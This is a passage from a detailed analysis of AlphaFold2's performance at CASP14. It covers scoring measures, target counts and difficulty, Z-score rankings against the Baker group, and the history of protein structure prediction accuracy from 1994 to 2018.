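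The table compares AlphaFold2 with the best rival on GDC_SC for each target, so AlphaFold2's average lead over any single group on that measure was at least this large. Those rivals did not always have the best GDT_TS. On T1064, another group's first model scored 42.9, so the table slightly overstates the GDT_TS lead and understates how much wider the lead is on GDC_SC. Seven targets are a small sample, but the pattern holds across all 38 difficult units, where AlphaFold2's total Z-score was higher on GDC_SC than on any other single measure.

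Kinch and colleagues caution that some of AlphaFold2's advantage on GDC_SC may come from its better backbones, since a side chain attached to a misplaced backbone will itself be misplaced. A high GDC_SC therefore does not prove that a method is better at modelling the side chains themselves.

The all-atom RMSD95 figures also seem to conflict with the GDC_SC result. Including side chains widens AlphaFold2's lead slightly in ångströms, from 1.8 to 2.0, but reduces the ratio from 2.9 to 2.3. The ratio falls because a poorly placed side chain adds proportionally little to the RMSD of a model whose backbone is already 3 Å off, while even a small side-chain error adds noticeably to that of a nearly perfect model. GDC_SC instead counts how many side chains pass each cutoff, and a model with a 3 Å backbone error will fail most of the tight ones, so side chains widen the lead most clearly on measures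 with tight cutoffs.

Pereira and colleagues used a side-chain score that depends much less on where the backbone lies. It measures how far the rotation angles of side-chain bonds differ from the experimental ones, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1. Most of the leading methods scored around 0.4 in every difficulty class. AlphaFold2 was clearly better in all four classes, and its side chains on hard targets were more accurate than those of other methods on easy ones. Better backbones probably still contributed, because side-chain and backbone angles tend to be right together. Unlike its GDT_HA, AlphaFold2's side-chain accuracy varied with target difficulty.

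The same score had barely improved before AlphaFold2. Excluding AlphaFold2, the best side chains of 2020 were only as accurate as the best of 2016 and 2018, even though backbones had improved considerably over those years. AlphaFold2's gain on this measure therefore can't be meaningfully converted into years of progress.

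## Hard and easy targets

The median of 92.4 covers every domain AlphaFold2 predicted at CASP14, both easy and hard. On free-modelling targets, the hardest class, its median was 87.0. The two are easy to confuse because DeepMind gave both in its announcement, above a bar chart that shows only free-modelling targets. Subtracting an earlier free-modelling median from 92.4 instead of 87.0 overstates the jump by 5.4 points.

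### What each figure covers

AlphaFold2's other summary scores also come from different sets of targets, and some use its first models while others use the best of five. The figures for all 92 units come from Jumper and colleagues, and those for the 38 difficult units from Kinch and colleagues:

| Units covered | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 92 | not stated | Median | 92.4 |
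| All 92 | First | Mean | 88.0 |
| All 92 | Best of five | Mean | 88.8 |
| All 92 | Best of five | Above 70 | 87 (95%) |
| All 92 | Best of five | Above 90 | 58 (63%) |
| Free modelling | Best of five | Median | 87.0 |
| 38 difficult | First | Mean | 84.6 |
| 38 difficult | First | Above 70 | 33 (87%) |
| 38 difficult | First | Above 80 | 29 (76%) |
| 38 difficult | First | Above 90 | 14 (37%) |

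The hard units are the 23 in the free-modelling class and the 15 in the borderline FM/TBM class. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* instead counts the borderline class as template-based, which leaves 23 hard units.

AlphaFold2's first models averaged 88.0 over 92 units and 84.6 over the 38 difficult ones, which implies an average of about 90.4 over the other 54. They averaged less than six points lower on difficult targets than on easier ones.

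The difference between difficult and easier units looks much larger when counting scores above 90. With a first model, 37% of the difficult units scored above 90. At least 14 of the 58 units above 90 were difficult, so up to 44 of the 54 easier units, or 81%, could have passed 90. The gap is so wide because 15 of the difficult units scored between 80 and 90.

The overall median is higher than the mean because a few very low scores pull the mean down. Either is a fair summary, but subtracting one method's mean from another's median would distort the gap by several points.

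### How many targets there were

Published target totals for CASP14 differ because they refer to different stages. The organisers released 84 targets. According to Kryshtafovych (2020), in *CASP14 data and statistics*, nine had no experimental structure in time and two went to a separate assessment. The assessors cancelled five more. Kinch and colleagues explain that three were only a single helix, one had an unverified structure, and one had a template with an identical sequence. That left 68 targets, which the assessors divided into 96 evaluation units.

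*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports AlphaFold2's average of 88 over 96 targets, but the correct number of targets is 92, because four of the 96 were sent only to servers.

AlphaFold2's best model scored above 70 on 87 units. The RMSD95 medians in the previous section are based on 87 domains, but this count is unrelated. CASP14 had 97 participating research groups, which may be the source of occasional references to 97 targets. A total of 93 matches neither the full list nor the list for human groups.

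### Accuracy against difficulty

An average hides how the improvement varied between easy and hard proteins. The trend lines from which Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimated a practical limit of about 90 show this variation. They plot the GDT_TS of the best model from any group against target difficulty, which depends on how closely a target's sequence and structure resemble those of proteins already solved. Each of the fourteen rounds has its own line:

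| | Easiest targets | Hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP13 (2018) | about 90 | just above 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | about 95 | about 85 |
| **Gain** | about 5 | just under 25 |

The lines for earlier rounds also start at about 90 but fall lower than the 2018 line. Before AlphaFold2, a method needed a good template to score near 90. The 2020 line drops only ten points over the whole range.

The 2020 line closely approximates AlphaFold2's accuracy, because another group scored higher than AlphaFold2 on only four targets. It is not exactly AlphaFold2's own line, though, and it includes the four units sent only to servers.

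The best models for each class show the same pattern. In the easiest class, the lowest score was 90 and many were above 95. In the free-modelling class, about 30% of the units had a model above 90, and 75% had one that scored at least 80.

Any single figure for the jump therefore depends on the mix of targets. Suppose the gain is 5 points on easy targets and 25 on hard ones. If one target in five is hard, the average gain is 9 points. If three in five are hard, it is 17 points with the same methods.

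The mix changes between rounds. Free-modelling units made up 24% of the total in 2020. According to the counts in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, they made up 36% in 2022, and the share in the easiest class also rose, from 28% to 43%. The assessors had automated the classification by then, which may explain some of the change.

AlphaFold2's average hardly depends on the mix of hard and easy targets. Difficult units were 41% of its total, and raising that share to 60% would lower its mean by only about one point. The same change would lower an older method's mean far more. An unusual set of targets therefore distorts the comparison mainly by changing the older method's score.

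The contrast between easy and hard targets also shrinks when the gain is measured as a share of the remaining distance to 100 instead of in points. On the easiest targets, the best score rose from 90 to 95, which removed half of that distance. On the hardest, it rose from just above 60 to 85, which removed about three fifths.

The gain in points is the better guide to how much users benefited. A biologist with a good template could already get a fairly accurate model in 2018, and raising its score from 90 to 95 changed little for most purposes. A biologist without a template went from a model with roughly the right fold to one with most of the details correct.

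### Why some hard targets scored so low

AlphaFold2's first models scored below 70 on five of the 38 difficult units. Two of these, T1027 and T1029, had experimental structures from NMR. The other three, T1047s1, T1047s2-D3 and T1070-D1, were parts of larger assemblies. Kinch and colleagues found no correlation between AlphaFold2's score and the length of the target.

The three lowest points on the organisers' chart, T1027, T1029 and T1047s1, pull down the hard end of the 2020 line. Leaving them out would raise AlphaFold2's mean on the difficult units from 84.6 to about 87. The low scores have different causes, and only one of the three is clearly due to a fault in the experiment.

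**T1029** is a bacterial protein of 125 residues whose structure was determined by NMR. AlphaFold2's models scored only 46 to 47 against the original structure, counting the residues whose positions were well defined. NMR produces signals that each indicate two hydrogen atoms lie close together, and researchers look for a structure that fits them. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that the original analysis had relied on unambiguous signals and left out many others. More than half of all the CASP14 models fitted the signals better than the original structure did. The researchers reanalysed the data and produced a revised structure, against which AlphaFold2 scored 89 to 90.

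They used AlphaFold2's models to guide the new analysis, so some of the agreement could be circular, but two other tests avoid this problem and indicate that the original structure was almost certainly wrong. The first used NMR measurements of the directions in which chemical bonds point. AlphaFold2's models fitted one set of these measurements better than the original structure did, even though the original team had used them to build its structure and AlphaFold2 had not. In a separate analysis, *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* compared the flexibility that each structure implies with the flexibility seen in the NMR data, and found that 51% of the predicted structures beat the best version of the original one.

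Correcting this one target would add about 1.2 points to AlphaFold2's mean on the difficult units and about 0.5 to its mean over all 92 units, but would barely change the medians. It would also change the ranking on T1029, one of the two difficult units on which AlphaFold2's first model did not rank first.

**T1027** is a light-producing enzyme from a marine organism. In the NMR structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in a pocket in the protein's core. AlphaFold2 filled the pocket with a helix from the end of the chain instead, and scored 66 to 67 on the well-defined residues. For this target, the experimental structure explains the data as a whole clearly better than AlphaFold2's model does. But the protein is very flexible, and a few NMR signals fit only AlphaFold2's arrangement, so a small fraction of the molecules may adopt it.

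AlphaFold2 did not score low on every NMR target. It scored 89 to 90 on T1055, the round's third NMR structure, and its best model fitted the NMR signals slightly better than the experimental structure did.

**T1047s1** is one of the proteins that make up a ring in the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that bacteria swim with. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 52 chains in the assembly, while Jumper and colleagues count 78. The chains interlock, with part of each one sitting in its neighbour's fold. Predictors received no information about the assembly and modelled the chain on its own, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues do not regard the mismatch as a failure of computation.

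The interlocking seems to explain only part of the error in AlphaFold2's first model, which scored 50.5. When Kinch and colleagues compared the model with a version of the target in which the swapped segment folds back onto its own chain, the score rose only to 59.7, so most of the error was elsewhere. According to Jumper and colleagues, the model had a long sheet of strands at the wrong angle to the rest of the domain and curled it incorrectly. They suspect that the number of chains in the assembly also contributed to this, so the missing information about the other chains may explain more than the nine points. Still, the structure was in principle predictable from the sequence, and the model was wrong.

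The other two low scores have similar causes. T1047s2-D3 belongs to the same ring. T1070-D1 is part of a virus's tail fibre, and more than half of its 76 residues form a defined structure only when three copies of the chain come together.

### Poorer experimental data for harder proteins

Even without these outliers, hard targets tend to have less precise experimental structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 90% of the targets in the easiest class came from higher-resolution X-ray data. Most of the free-modelling targets came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-electron microscopy or NMR. Proteins from well-studied families usually have templates, which make them easier to predict, and also tend to produce good crystals.

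Some of the ten-point drop along the 2020 line may therefore reflect errors in the experiments. The organisers could not tell how much, because target difficulty and data quality are closely correlated. They consider it possible that AlphaFold2 gained nothing from templates and that the whole difference between classes comes from data quality.

Experimental error also lowers an accurate model's score more than a poor one's. Suppose an experiment misplaces a residue by 0.4 Å. A model that places the residue 0.8 Å from its true position might then appear to be 1.2 Å off, which is outside the 1 Å cutoff, so it loses a quarter of its credit for that residue. A model that is 6 Å off gets the same low credit either way. AlphaFold2's true lead over weaker methods on hard targets was therefore probably somewhat larger than its measured lead.

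### How splitting proteins changes the scores

The scores also depend on where the assessors divided each protein. T1053, a bacterial protein of 576 residues, has one domain that resembles a protein kinase (a common type of enzyme) and another that is a bundle of helices. Most groups did much better on the separate domains than on the whole protein, so the assessors split it into two units.

AlphaFold2 scored well on T1053 even without the split. Kinch and colleagues report a score of 89.4 for its model of the whole protein, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues give 93, possibly for another of its five models. Splitting T1053 therefore helped the other groups far more than it helped AlphaFold2 and made AlphaFold2's lead look smaller.

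Splitting a protein can also help AlphaFold2's score. It predicted the two halves of the transporter T1024 accurately, but its best model of the whole protein scored only 79.3 because the angle between the halves was slightly off. The official averages use the separate halves, so they leave out this error.

A split protein also counts more than once in the average. In their conference slides, Kinch and colleagues list 19 targets that they split into 48 units, half of the total of 96. A small domain has the same weight as one several times its length.

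The free-modelling class is especially unbalanced, because eight of its 23 units are pieces of the large viral polymerase. AlphaFold2 averaged about 84 on these eight pieces, based on the scores that Jumper and colleagues list. That is close to its mean on all the difficult units, so the polymerase has little effect on its average. The polymerase may affect other groups' averages more. Kinch and colleagues found that groups that had not searched metagenomic databases, which hold sequences from environmental samples, did badly on some targets, including three of these pieces.

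Domains from the same protein are not independent tests, because a method that finds few related sequences for one may well have the same trouble with the next. The free-modelling results therefore rest on fewer than 23 independent cases. The confidence intervals for RMSD95 in the previous section are probably a little too narrow because they treat every domain as independent.

### A harder set of targets than in earlier rounds

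The CASP14 targets were harder than those of previous rounds. Kryshtafovych reported this at the CASP14 conference after comparing how closely the available templates matched the targets in each round. The classification by Kinch and colleagues supports this, with 46% of evaluation units belonging to the same protein family as a known structure in 2018 but only 25% in 2020. Viral proteins, which evolve quickly and diverge from their relatives, made up 44% of the 2020 set. Unusually complex folds were also more common in that set than among known protein structures.

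A raw comparison between the two rounds therefore understates the improvement, and the trend lines show roughly by how much. From the easiest targets to the hardest, the best scores fell by nearly 30 points in 2018 and by 10 points in 2020. If the average target moved a tenth of the way toward the hard end of the difficulty axis between the rounds, the 2018 methods would have scored about 3 points lower on the 2020 targets than on the 2018 ones. Subtracting the 2018 average from the 2020 average would miss those 3 points. The actual shift could be larger or smaller, but the difference between the averages is an underestimate as long as the 2020 targets were harder.

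The measure of difficulty depends on what the assessors could find in public sequence databases, but many entrants also searched large metagenomic collections. Some targets may therefore have been easier for those entrants than the measure indicates. Kinch and colleagues checked this afterwards and found that the larger databases added few relatives for the proteins that had lacked them, so the effect was probably small.

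Better predictions also encourage assessors to keep more domains together, as they did in CASP14. According to *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, one consideration is whether any group has placed two domains correctly relative to each other.

The difficulty classes also change because the assessors take into account how well the leading servers did on each target. The small protein T1065s2 has a new fold, which would normally suggest free modelling, but servers predicted it unusually well and it ended up in the borderline class. Three other targets, each a simple pair of helices, had no recognisable relatives but went into the harder template-based class. As servers improve, more of the easier targets leave the free-modelling class. A free-modelling median from 2020 may therefore describe a harder group of proteins than one from 2010.

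## The margin over the second-best group

AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 in CASP's official ranking, and the runner-up, an entry from David Baker's laboratory, scored 90.8. Each score is a sum of Z-scores over 92 domains. A Z-score measures how many standard deviations a prediction lies above or below the average entry for the same target. AlphaFold2's total is 2.7 times the runner-up's, but this does not mean its predictions were 2.7 times as accurate.

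### How CASP calculates the ranking

CASP takes every group's first model for a domain and processes the GDT_TS scores in four steps:

1. Find the average and the standard deviation of the scores, and use them to calculate each model's Z-score.
2. Remove any model with a Z-score below −2.
3. Recalculate the average, the standard deviation and the Z-scores without those models.
4. Raise any Z-score below a chosen floor to that floor, which is either −2 or 0.

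A group's total is the sum of its Z-scores over all the domains. Removing the worst models in step 2 stops a few failures from inflating the standard deviation, and the floor limits how much one bad prediction can lower a group's total. Pereira and colleagues used a floor of zero in their own assessment so that groups trying new methods would lose less when those methods failed.

Take an invented target with ten entries. The best scores 90, the runner-up 72, seven others 54 each, and one failed model 20:

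| Entry | GDT_TS | First Z-score | Recalculated | With floor of −2 | With floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Runner-up | 72 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seven others (each) | 54 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Failed model | 20 | −2.18 | −3.33 | −2.00 | 0 |

The average is initially 56 and the standard deviation 16.5, so the failed model has a z-score below −2 and is excluded. Without it, the average rises to 60 and the standard deviation falls to 12. The best model is then 30 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the average, and the runner-up is 12 points, or one standard deviation, above it.

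With the floor of −2, a skipped domain also counts as −2. One entry in the CASP14 table attempted a single domain, did well on it, and finished with a total of −181.3. AlphaFold2 and the Baker entry both attempted all 92 domains, so skipped domains do not affect the gap between them.

### Why the ratio of 2.7 is not a ratio of accuracy

In the invented example, the best entry's Z-score is 2.5 times the runner-up's, but its GDT_TS is only 1.25 times as high. A Z-score of zero represents the average entry, not a worthless prediction. The official ratio therefore means that AlphaFold2 was, on average, 2.7 times as far above the average entry as the Baker group was. This is close to the ratio of 2.9 between the median backbone errors of AlphaFold2 and the next best entry, but the two ratios are not necessarily related.

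The ratio also depends on who else enters. Suppose laboratories add nine more versions of the typical method to the invented target, each scoring 54. Or suppose that three weak entries scoring 36 join instead:

| Entries for the invented target | Best | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Nine more scoring 54 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.2 |
| Three more scoring 36 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 1.9 |

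The leader is 18 GDT_TS points ahead in every row. The near-copies narrow the spread and raise both Z-scores. The weak entries lower the average, which increases the runner-up's distance above it by a larger proportion than the leader's. They also widen the spread enough that the failed model is no longer excluded.

CASP14 had many closely related entries and many weak ones. Of the 146 entries in the official table, seven came from Yang Zhang's laboratory, six had tFold in their names and seven had MULTICOM. Kinch and colleagues found that the tFold entries had similar scores across the difficult targets, as did the MULTICOM servers. The fourth-placed entry, FEIG-R2, refined the predictions of one of Zhang's servers. Many other entries scored well below average, and some attempted only a few domains.

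AlphaFold2's lead remains large under reasonable changes to the scoring method. Its average Z-score per domain was 2.65, against 0.99 for the Baker entry. Raising the minimum Z-score from −2 to 0 increases the Baker total only from 90.8 to 92.1. AlphaFold2's total stays at 244.0, which means it did not score below the average entry on any domain. The change matters more lower in the table, where it moves one entry from 20th place to 12th.

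Two teams of assessors also ranked the groups with other formulas. For the 38 difficult units, Kinch and colleagues combined GDT_TS with a score for the arrangement of helices and strands, and gave a small weight to physical realism. AlphaFold2 averaged 2.51 and the Baker entry 1.02. Pereira and colleagues covered all difficulty classes and combined Z-scores for nine measures, including GDT_HA, lDDT and the angles of side-chain bonds. They ranked groups by median instead of total score, because a total rewards groups for entering more targets and can favour a group that usually does badly but models one protein very well. AlphaFold2's median was 2.2, and the two leading Baker entries scored about 1.0.

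AlphaFold2's lead also holds among the strongest groups. Kinch and colleagues compared the 50 groups with the highest average GDT_TS on the difficult units, excluding those that had skipped more than two. They used principal component analysis, which condenses each group's scores into a few numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible. AlphaFold2 lay far outside the region that should contain 95% of groups like the other human entrants. One of the Baker entries lay just outside it.

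### The lead in GDT_TS points

On the 38 difficult units, AlphaFold2's first models had an average GDT_TS of 84.6. Kinch and colleagues compared this with the best first model from any other group on each target. Those models averaged 66.5, which is 18.1 points lower.

A single rival could have matched the pooled average of 66.5 only by producing the best model on every target, so AlphaFold2's average lead over the Baker group, or any other single entry, must have been at least 18.1 points on this scale. No user of these methods in 2020 could have picked out the pooled models, because choosing the best of more than a hundred predictions for each protein requires knowing its actual structure.

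AlphaFold2's lead over the Baker group on difficult targets was probably somewhat more than 20 points, but this is an estimate. The two leading Baker entries predicted the correct fold for about 28 and 30 of the 38 units, compared with 31 for all of AlphaFold2's rivals pooled. Pooling therefore added few correct folds to those from Baker's laboratory, though it could still have added models with better details.

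In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold2 with the next best method on individual targets. At one extreme, AlphaFold2 led by around 70 points, scoring almost 90 where the other method scored about 20, no better than a random model. At the other, it led by perhaps ten points, scoring well above 90 where the other method was already in the mid-eighties.

AlphaFold2 had one of its largest leads on a difficult target with the coronavirus protein ORF8 (target T1064). It scored 87.0, which was 44.1 points above the best rival model's 42.9. That model came from Xianmingpan, a group that ranked only 123rd of 146 entries by average Z-score. It had most of the overall arrangement roughly right but misplaced the strand at the start of the chain. *CASP14* (2020), an account of the conference by a member of the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, describes the models from the better-known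 Baker and Zhang groups as having the wrong topology in the protein's core.

On T1094-D2, part of a viral polymerase, the gap was only 1.2 points. FEIG-R2 refined a Zhang-Server model, raising its score from 78.3 to 89.0. Such refinement was fairly reliable when the starting model had the right fold. It improved 21 of the 23 Zhang-Server models that began above 50, by an average of five points.

On about 40% of the difficult units, another group's first model came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score. If AlphaFold2 scored 85, for example, the other model scored at least 72. But it was not always the same group that came close. AlphaFold2's lead over any particular group came partly from doing well on proteins where that group failed, and every other group failed on some.

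### How many targets AlphaFold2 won

AlphaFold2 was the best method on 88 of 97 targets by AlQuraishi's count, and on 89 of 97 by Pereira and colleagues' count. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four targets. Kinch and colleagues find that AlphaFold2's first model ranked highest on 36 of the 38 difficult units.

Most of the disagreement comes from the denominator. AlphaFold2 attempted 92 units, so a total of 97 includes at least five that it could not have won. Four losses among 92 leave 88 wins, which is AlQuraishi's figure. Pereira and colleagues count one more win, which could reflect a different accuracy measure or a near-tie. AlphaFold2 won about 96% of the units it attempted, close to its 95% on the difficult units (36 of 38).

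The two difficult units that AlphaFold2 lost were unusual. The original experimental structure of T1029 was almost certainly wrong. AlphaFold2 came third on that target, and the top first model came from Kiharalab_Z_Server, an automatic entry whose average Z-score over the whole round was below zero. T1047s2-D3 is part of the bacterial flagellum ring and takes its shape partly from neighbouring chains. Neither loss suggests that a rival method was generally as good as AlphaFold2.

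A win count shows how consistently AlphaFold2 beat the other groups, but the GDT_TS margin is needed to show by how much. AlphaFold2's 1.2-point lead on T1094-D2 counts as one win, the same as its 44.1-point lead on T1064. A method that was one point better than everyone else on every target would win all of them.

### The usual gap between first and second place

AlQuraishi recalls that the leading groups, especially those of Baker and Zhang, usually finished almost level. He names DeepMind's 2018 entry as the only real exception in recent memory, and that system was best on about a third of the targets. CASP's ranking tables allow a comparison over a longer period. The organisers recalculated the results of the early rounds in 2019 with updated programs, and the figures below for CASP4, CASP5, CASP6 and CASP8 come from those tables. The CASP13 figures come from that round's own ranking.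 All use GDT_TS Z-scores with a floor of −2:

| Round | First | Second | Totals | Ratio | Lead in average Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP4 (2000) | Baker | Murzin | 76.9 and 36.2 | 2.1 | −0.06 |
| CASP5 (2002) | Baker | BioInfo.PL | 63.2 and 62.5 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| CASP6 (2004) | Ginalski | Baker | 103.5 and 92.8 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| CASP8 (2008) | Baker | Zhang | 72.1 and 61.4 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
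| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold | Zhang | 120.4 and 107.6 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold2 | Baker | 244.0 and 90.8 | 2.7 | 1.67 |

In four of the five rounds before CASP14, the winner's total was at most 20% higher than the runner-up's. One of the four was 2018, when AlphaFold's total was 12% higher than the Zhang group's. AlphaFold2's margin at CASP14 was larger than in any of those four rounds.

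In 2000, the second-placed Murzin group attempted only 23 domains, against 51 for Baker, and the recalculated tables do not penalise a group for skipping targets. Murzin's average Z-score was slightly higher than Baker's, so much of the gap in totals reflects the number of domains attempted.

Baker's lead in 2000 looks larger if we count only the groups that attempted about as many domains as Baker did. The best of these, the Friesner group, attempted 50 domains and had a total of 28.4. Baker's total was 2.7 times as high, the same ratio as AlphaFold2's in 2020, so a ratio of this size between two groups with similar coverage was not new.

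The difference between the top two groups' averages is better than the ratio for comparing the two rounds. In 2000, Baker's average was 1.51 and Friesner's was 0.57, a lead of 0.94 standard deviations. AlphaFold2's lead over Baker in 2020 was 1.67, nearly twice as large. The ratio was so high in 2000 partly because Friesner's average, the denominator, was low. Even the difference allows only a rough comparison, because the size of a standard deviation depends on the spread of the entries in each round.

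### Progress among the other groups

Z-scores cannot show whether the field as a whole improved. If every group gained ten GDT_TS points on every target, all their Z-scores would stay the same. Kinch and colleagues used the automatic server BAKER-ROBETTA as a baseline because its method had not changed since CASP13. Its average Z-score in the CASP14 table was −0.47, clearly below the middle of the field, which gives some idea of how far the average had moved by 2020.

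GDT_TS gives a more direct measure of progress. At CASP13 in 2018, the top models for difficult targets, including AlphaFold's, averaged 62. At CASP14, the best first models averaged 66.5 without AlphaFold2. The other groups had improved by 4.5 points on the best results of the whole field two years earlier. The real gain was probably larger, because the 2020 targets were harder.

Including AlphaFold2 raises the 2020 average to at least 84.6, a gain of 22.6 points since 2018. The other groups' improvement is about a fifth of that. If the harder targets lowered scores by three points, the corrected gains would be 7.5 points for the other groups and 25.6 points with AlphaFold2 included, and the other groups' share would be about 29%. With or without this correction, AlphaFold2 accounts for most of the improvement between the rounds.

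Automatic servers also improved. The best server model for each difficult target averaged 61, almost the same as the 62 that all groups together had reached in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also find that CASP14 servers performed about as well as the best of all groups at CASP13. Some of these servers were public, so biologists could use methods close to the previous round's best without waiting for DeepMind to release anything.

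The other groups' best models also did much better than copying a known structure would have. Kinch and colleagues compared each difficult target with the most similar structure in the databases. The best model from the other groups was closer to the target than that structure in 35 of 38 cases, and its similarity score was nearly twice as high on average. AlphaFold2's models were closer in all 38 cases, and their similarity scores were almost two and a half times as high on average.

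Pereira and colleagues conclude that the runner-up of 2020, an updated version of a Baker method called trRosetta, was more accurate than AlphaFold (2018). The two never competed on the same targets, because DeepMind did not enter the older system at CASP14. Instead, the assessors took the best model for each target in the last three rounds and plotted its accuracy against the target's difficulty. With AlphaFold2 removed, the 2020 curve was slightly above the 2018 curve for backbone accuracy, but the improvement did not extend to side chains. Most of the models behind that 2020 curve came from Baker's laboratory. This is good evidence that the best methods outside DeepMind had moved past AlphaFold (2018), although a direct test would be stronger.

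However, the other groups' progress depended partly on DeepMind's earlier work. According to the Oxford account, both the Baker and Zhang groups had adopted many ideas from AlphaFold (2018), including using deep learning to predict the information they then used to build the structure. If DeepMind had never entered CASP, the field could well have scored lower than the 66.5 that remains when AlphaFold2 is removed from the 2020 results.

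## Accuracy at CASP from 1994 to 2018

Expressing AlphaFold2's gain in years requires a record of how accurate earlier methods were. Each CASP round uses new proteins, and the published series cover different targets and groups and average the scores differently. But they broadly agree that accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds, barely changed for about ten years, and then rose again between 2014 and 2018.

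### Early rounds and better searches for relatives

At CASP1 in 1994, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Even with a template, entrants struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template itself, because they failed to find the best template or misaligned the two sequences. CASP2 showed small signs of progress on the hardest proteins, and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Pereira and colleagues report that the best CASP2 models scored above 80 on easy targets and below 20 on hard ones, about the score of a random model.

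Most of the gains over the next three rounds came from better tools for finding a protein's relatives. Related proteins keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged too far for a simple comparison to reveal the relationship. Entrants began using the search program PSI-BLAST at CASP3 in 1998 and another, HMMER, at CASP4 in 2000. These programs found more distant relatives and aligned the sequences more accurately, which helped most with targets of intermediate difficulty.

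Proteins with no relative of known structure benefited much less. Methods based on the physics of folding had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. CASP's summary of its progress dates the first reasonably accurate template-free model to CASP4 and describes later advances as mainly for proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the highest median score across all targets at 47 in 1994 and about 60 by CASP5 in 2002, and says it then stagnated. These figures remain unconfirmed, because Guinness cites no source for them and CASP's summary contains neither. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*, report that the GDT_TS of typical template-based models of middling difficulty roughly doubled between 1994 and 2006, but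 they give no overall median. The Guinness entry also contains at least one error. It says AlphaFold2 takes a few weeks to reach an answer, but DeepMind's team reports less than a day per prediction.

Even if the figure of 47 is correct, it is a poor starting point for a trend. CASP introduced GDT_TS in 1998, so someone must have calculated the 1994 score later. CASP's recalculated table for 1994 lists 27 groups. Of these, 20 attempted three domains or fewer, including seven that attempted only one. A group could therefore have had the round's highest median by predicting a single easy protein. The table ranks groups by Z-score, so it does not show whether 47 is correct.

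### Ten flat years on hard targets

By 2006, progress had slowed. Moult and colleagues found only modest changes since the 2004 round and wrote that the template-free methods that had caused such excitement from CASP4 onward "seem to have run out of steam". *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes overall progress as largely at a standstill from CASP5 until CASP12 in 2016, based on the organisers' trend lines for the best models.

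The bar chart in DeepMind's 2020 announcement shows the best team's median score on free-modelling targets in each round from 2006 to 2020. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reproduced the chart, and Our World in Data (2022) turned it into a dataset, so neither independently confirms DeepMind's figures. The AI Index chart has no scores beside its points. Our World in Data's numbers are approximate because it traced them from the chart with WebPlotDigitizer.

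The newsletter Dynamically Typed gives rough levels for the years before AlphaFold2. With DeepMind's own figure for 2020, they make the following outline:

| Rounds | Best team's median on free-modelling targets |
|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP12 (2006–2016) | not significantly above 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | nearly 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87.0 |

The newsletter mistakenly compares the earlier levels with 92.4, the median over all targets. It also states that no model had scored significantly above 40 before 2018, which is true only of medians like these. One template-free model scored 75 in 2006, and another scored 81 in 2016. Our World in Data's title, "Top accuracy of protein structure predictions at CASP competitions", is easy to misread in a similar way because it does not mention free modelling.

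For *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi made a separate chart, also without printed values, of the mean GDT_TS of the top two groups in each round's free-modelling category. He describes the curve as basically flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012. DeepMind used medians, so the flat period does not depend on the choice between mean and median.

Methods still improved in ways that these averages hardly show. Moult and colleagues found that the number of template-based models that beat the best single template by more than 10% in GDT_TS rose from none in 2002 to four in 2004 and seven in 2006. Automatic servers had also nearly caught up with human teams, which made good predictions available to biologists who could not spend weeks on one protein.

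### Co-evolution and the gains of 2014 to 2018

The next advance came from co-evolution. When two residues touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other to keep the protein working. Researchers can therefore compare the sequences of many related proteins, find positions that tend to change together, and infer which residues are close in space.

For years, this worked poorly because researchers analysed one pair of positions at a time. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may change together without touching. From around 2010, new statistical methods analysed all the pairs at once and separated direct contacts from indirect links much better. They still needed many related sequences. AlQuraishi explains that most free-modelling targets at CASP11 in 2014 had too few, so accuracy barely rose until CASP12.

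According to CASP's summary, the best group's average precision, meaning the share of its predicted contacts that were real, rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. In 2016, 26 methods outperformed the best method of 2014. Deep learning contributed to the improvement by extracting good contacts even from small protein families. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi credits a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Jinbo Xu with deep learning's first real impact on the field.

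Larger databases also helped. The computational biologist couteiral notes in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that some researchers attribute most of the decade's improvement in contact prediction to the growing number of known sequences.

Template-based predictions improved over the same years. CASP reports that their backbone accuracy rose more between 2014 and 2016 than in the preceding ten years, and that the gain from 2014 to 2018 was double that of 2004 to 2014. That is five times the yearly rate. More than half of the 2014–2018 gain on these targets must have come by 2016, before DeepMind entered.

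### How large AlphaFold's advance was in 2018

AlQuraishi measured the 2018 result against the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12. By this standard, AlphaFold (2018) advanced the best score by about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress. The runner-up, an automatic server from Yang Zhang's laboratory, gained almost exactly one round's worth.

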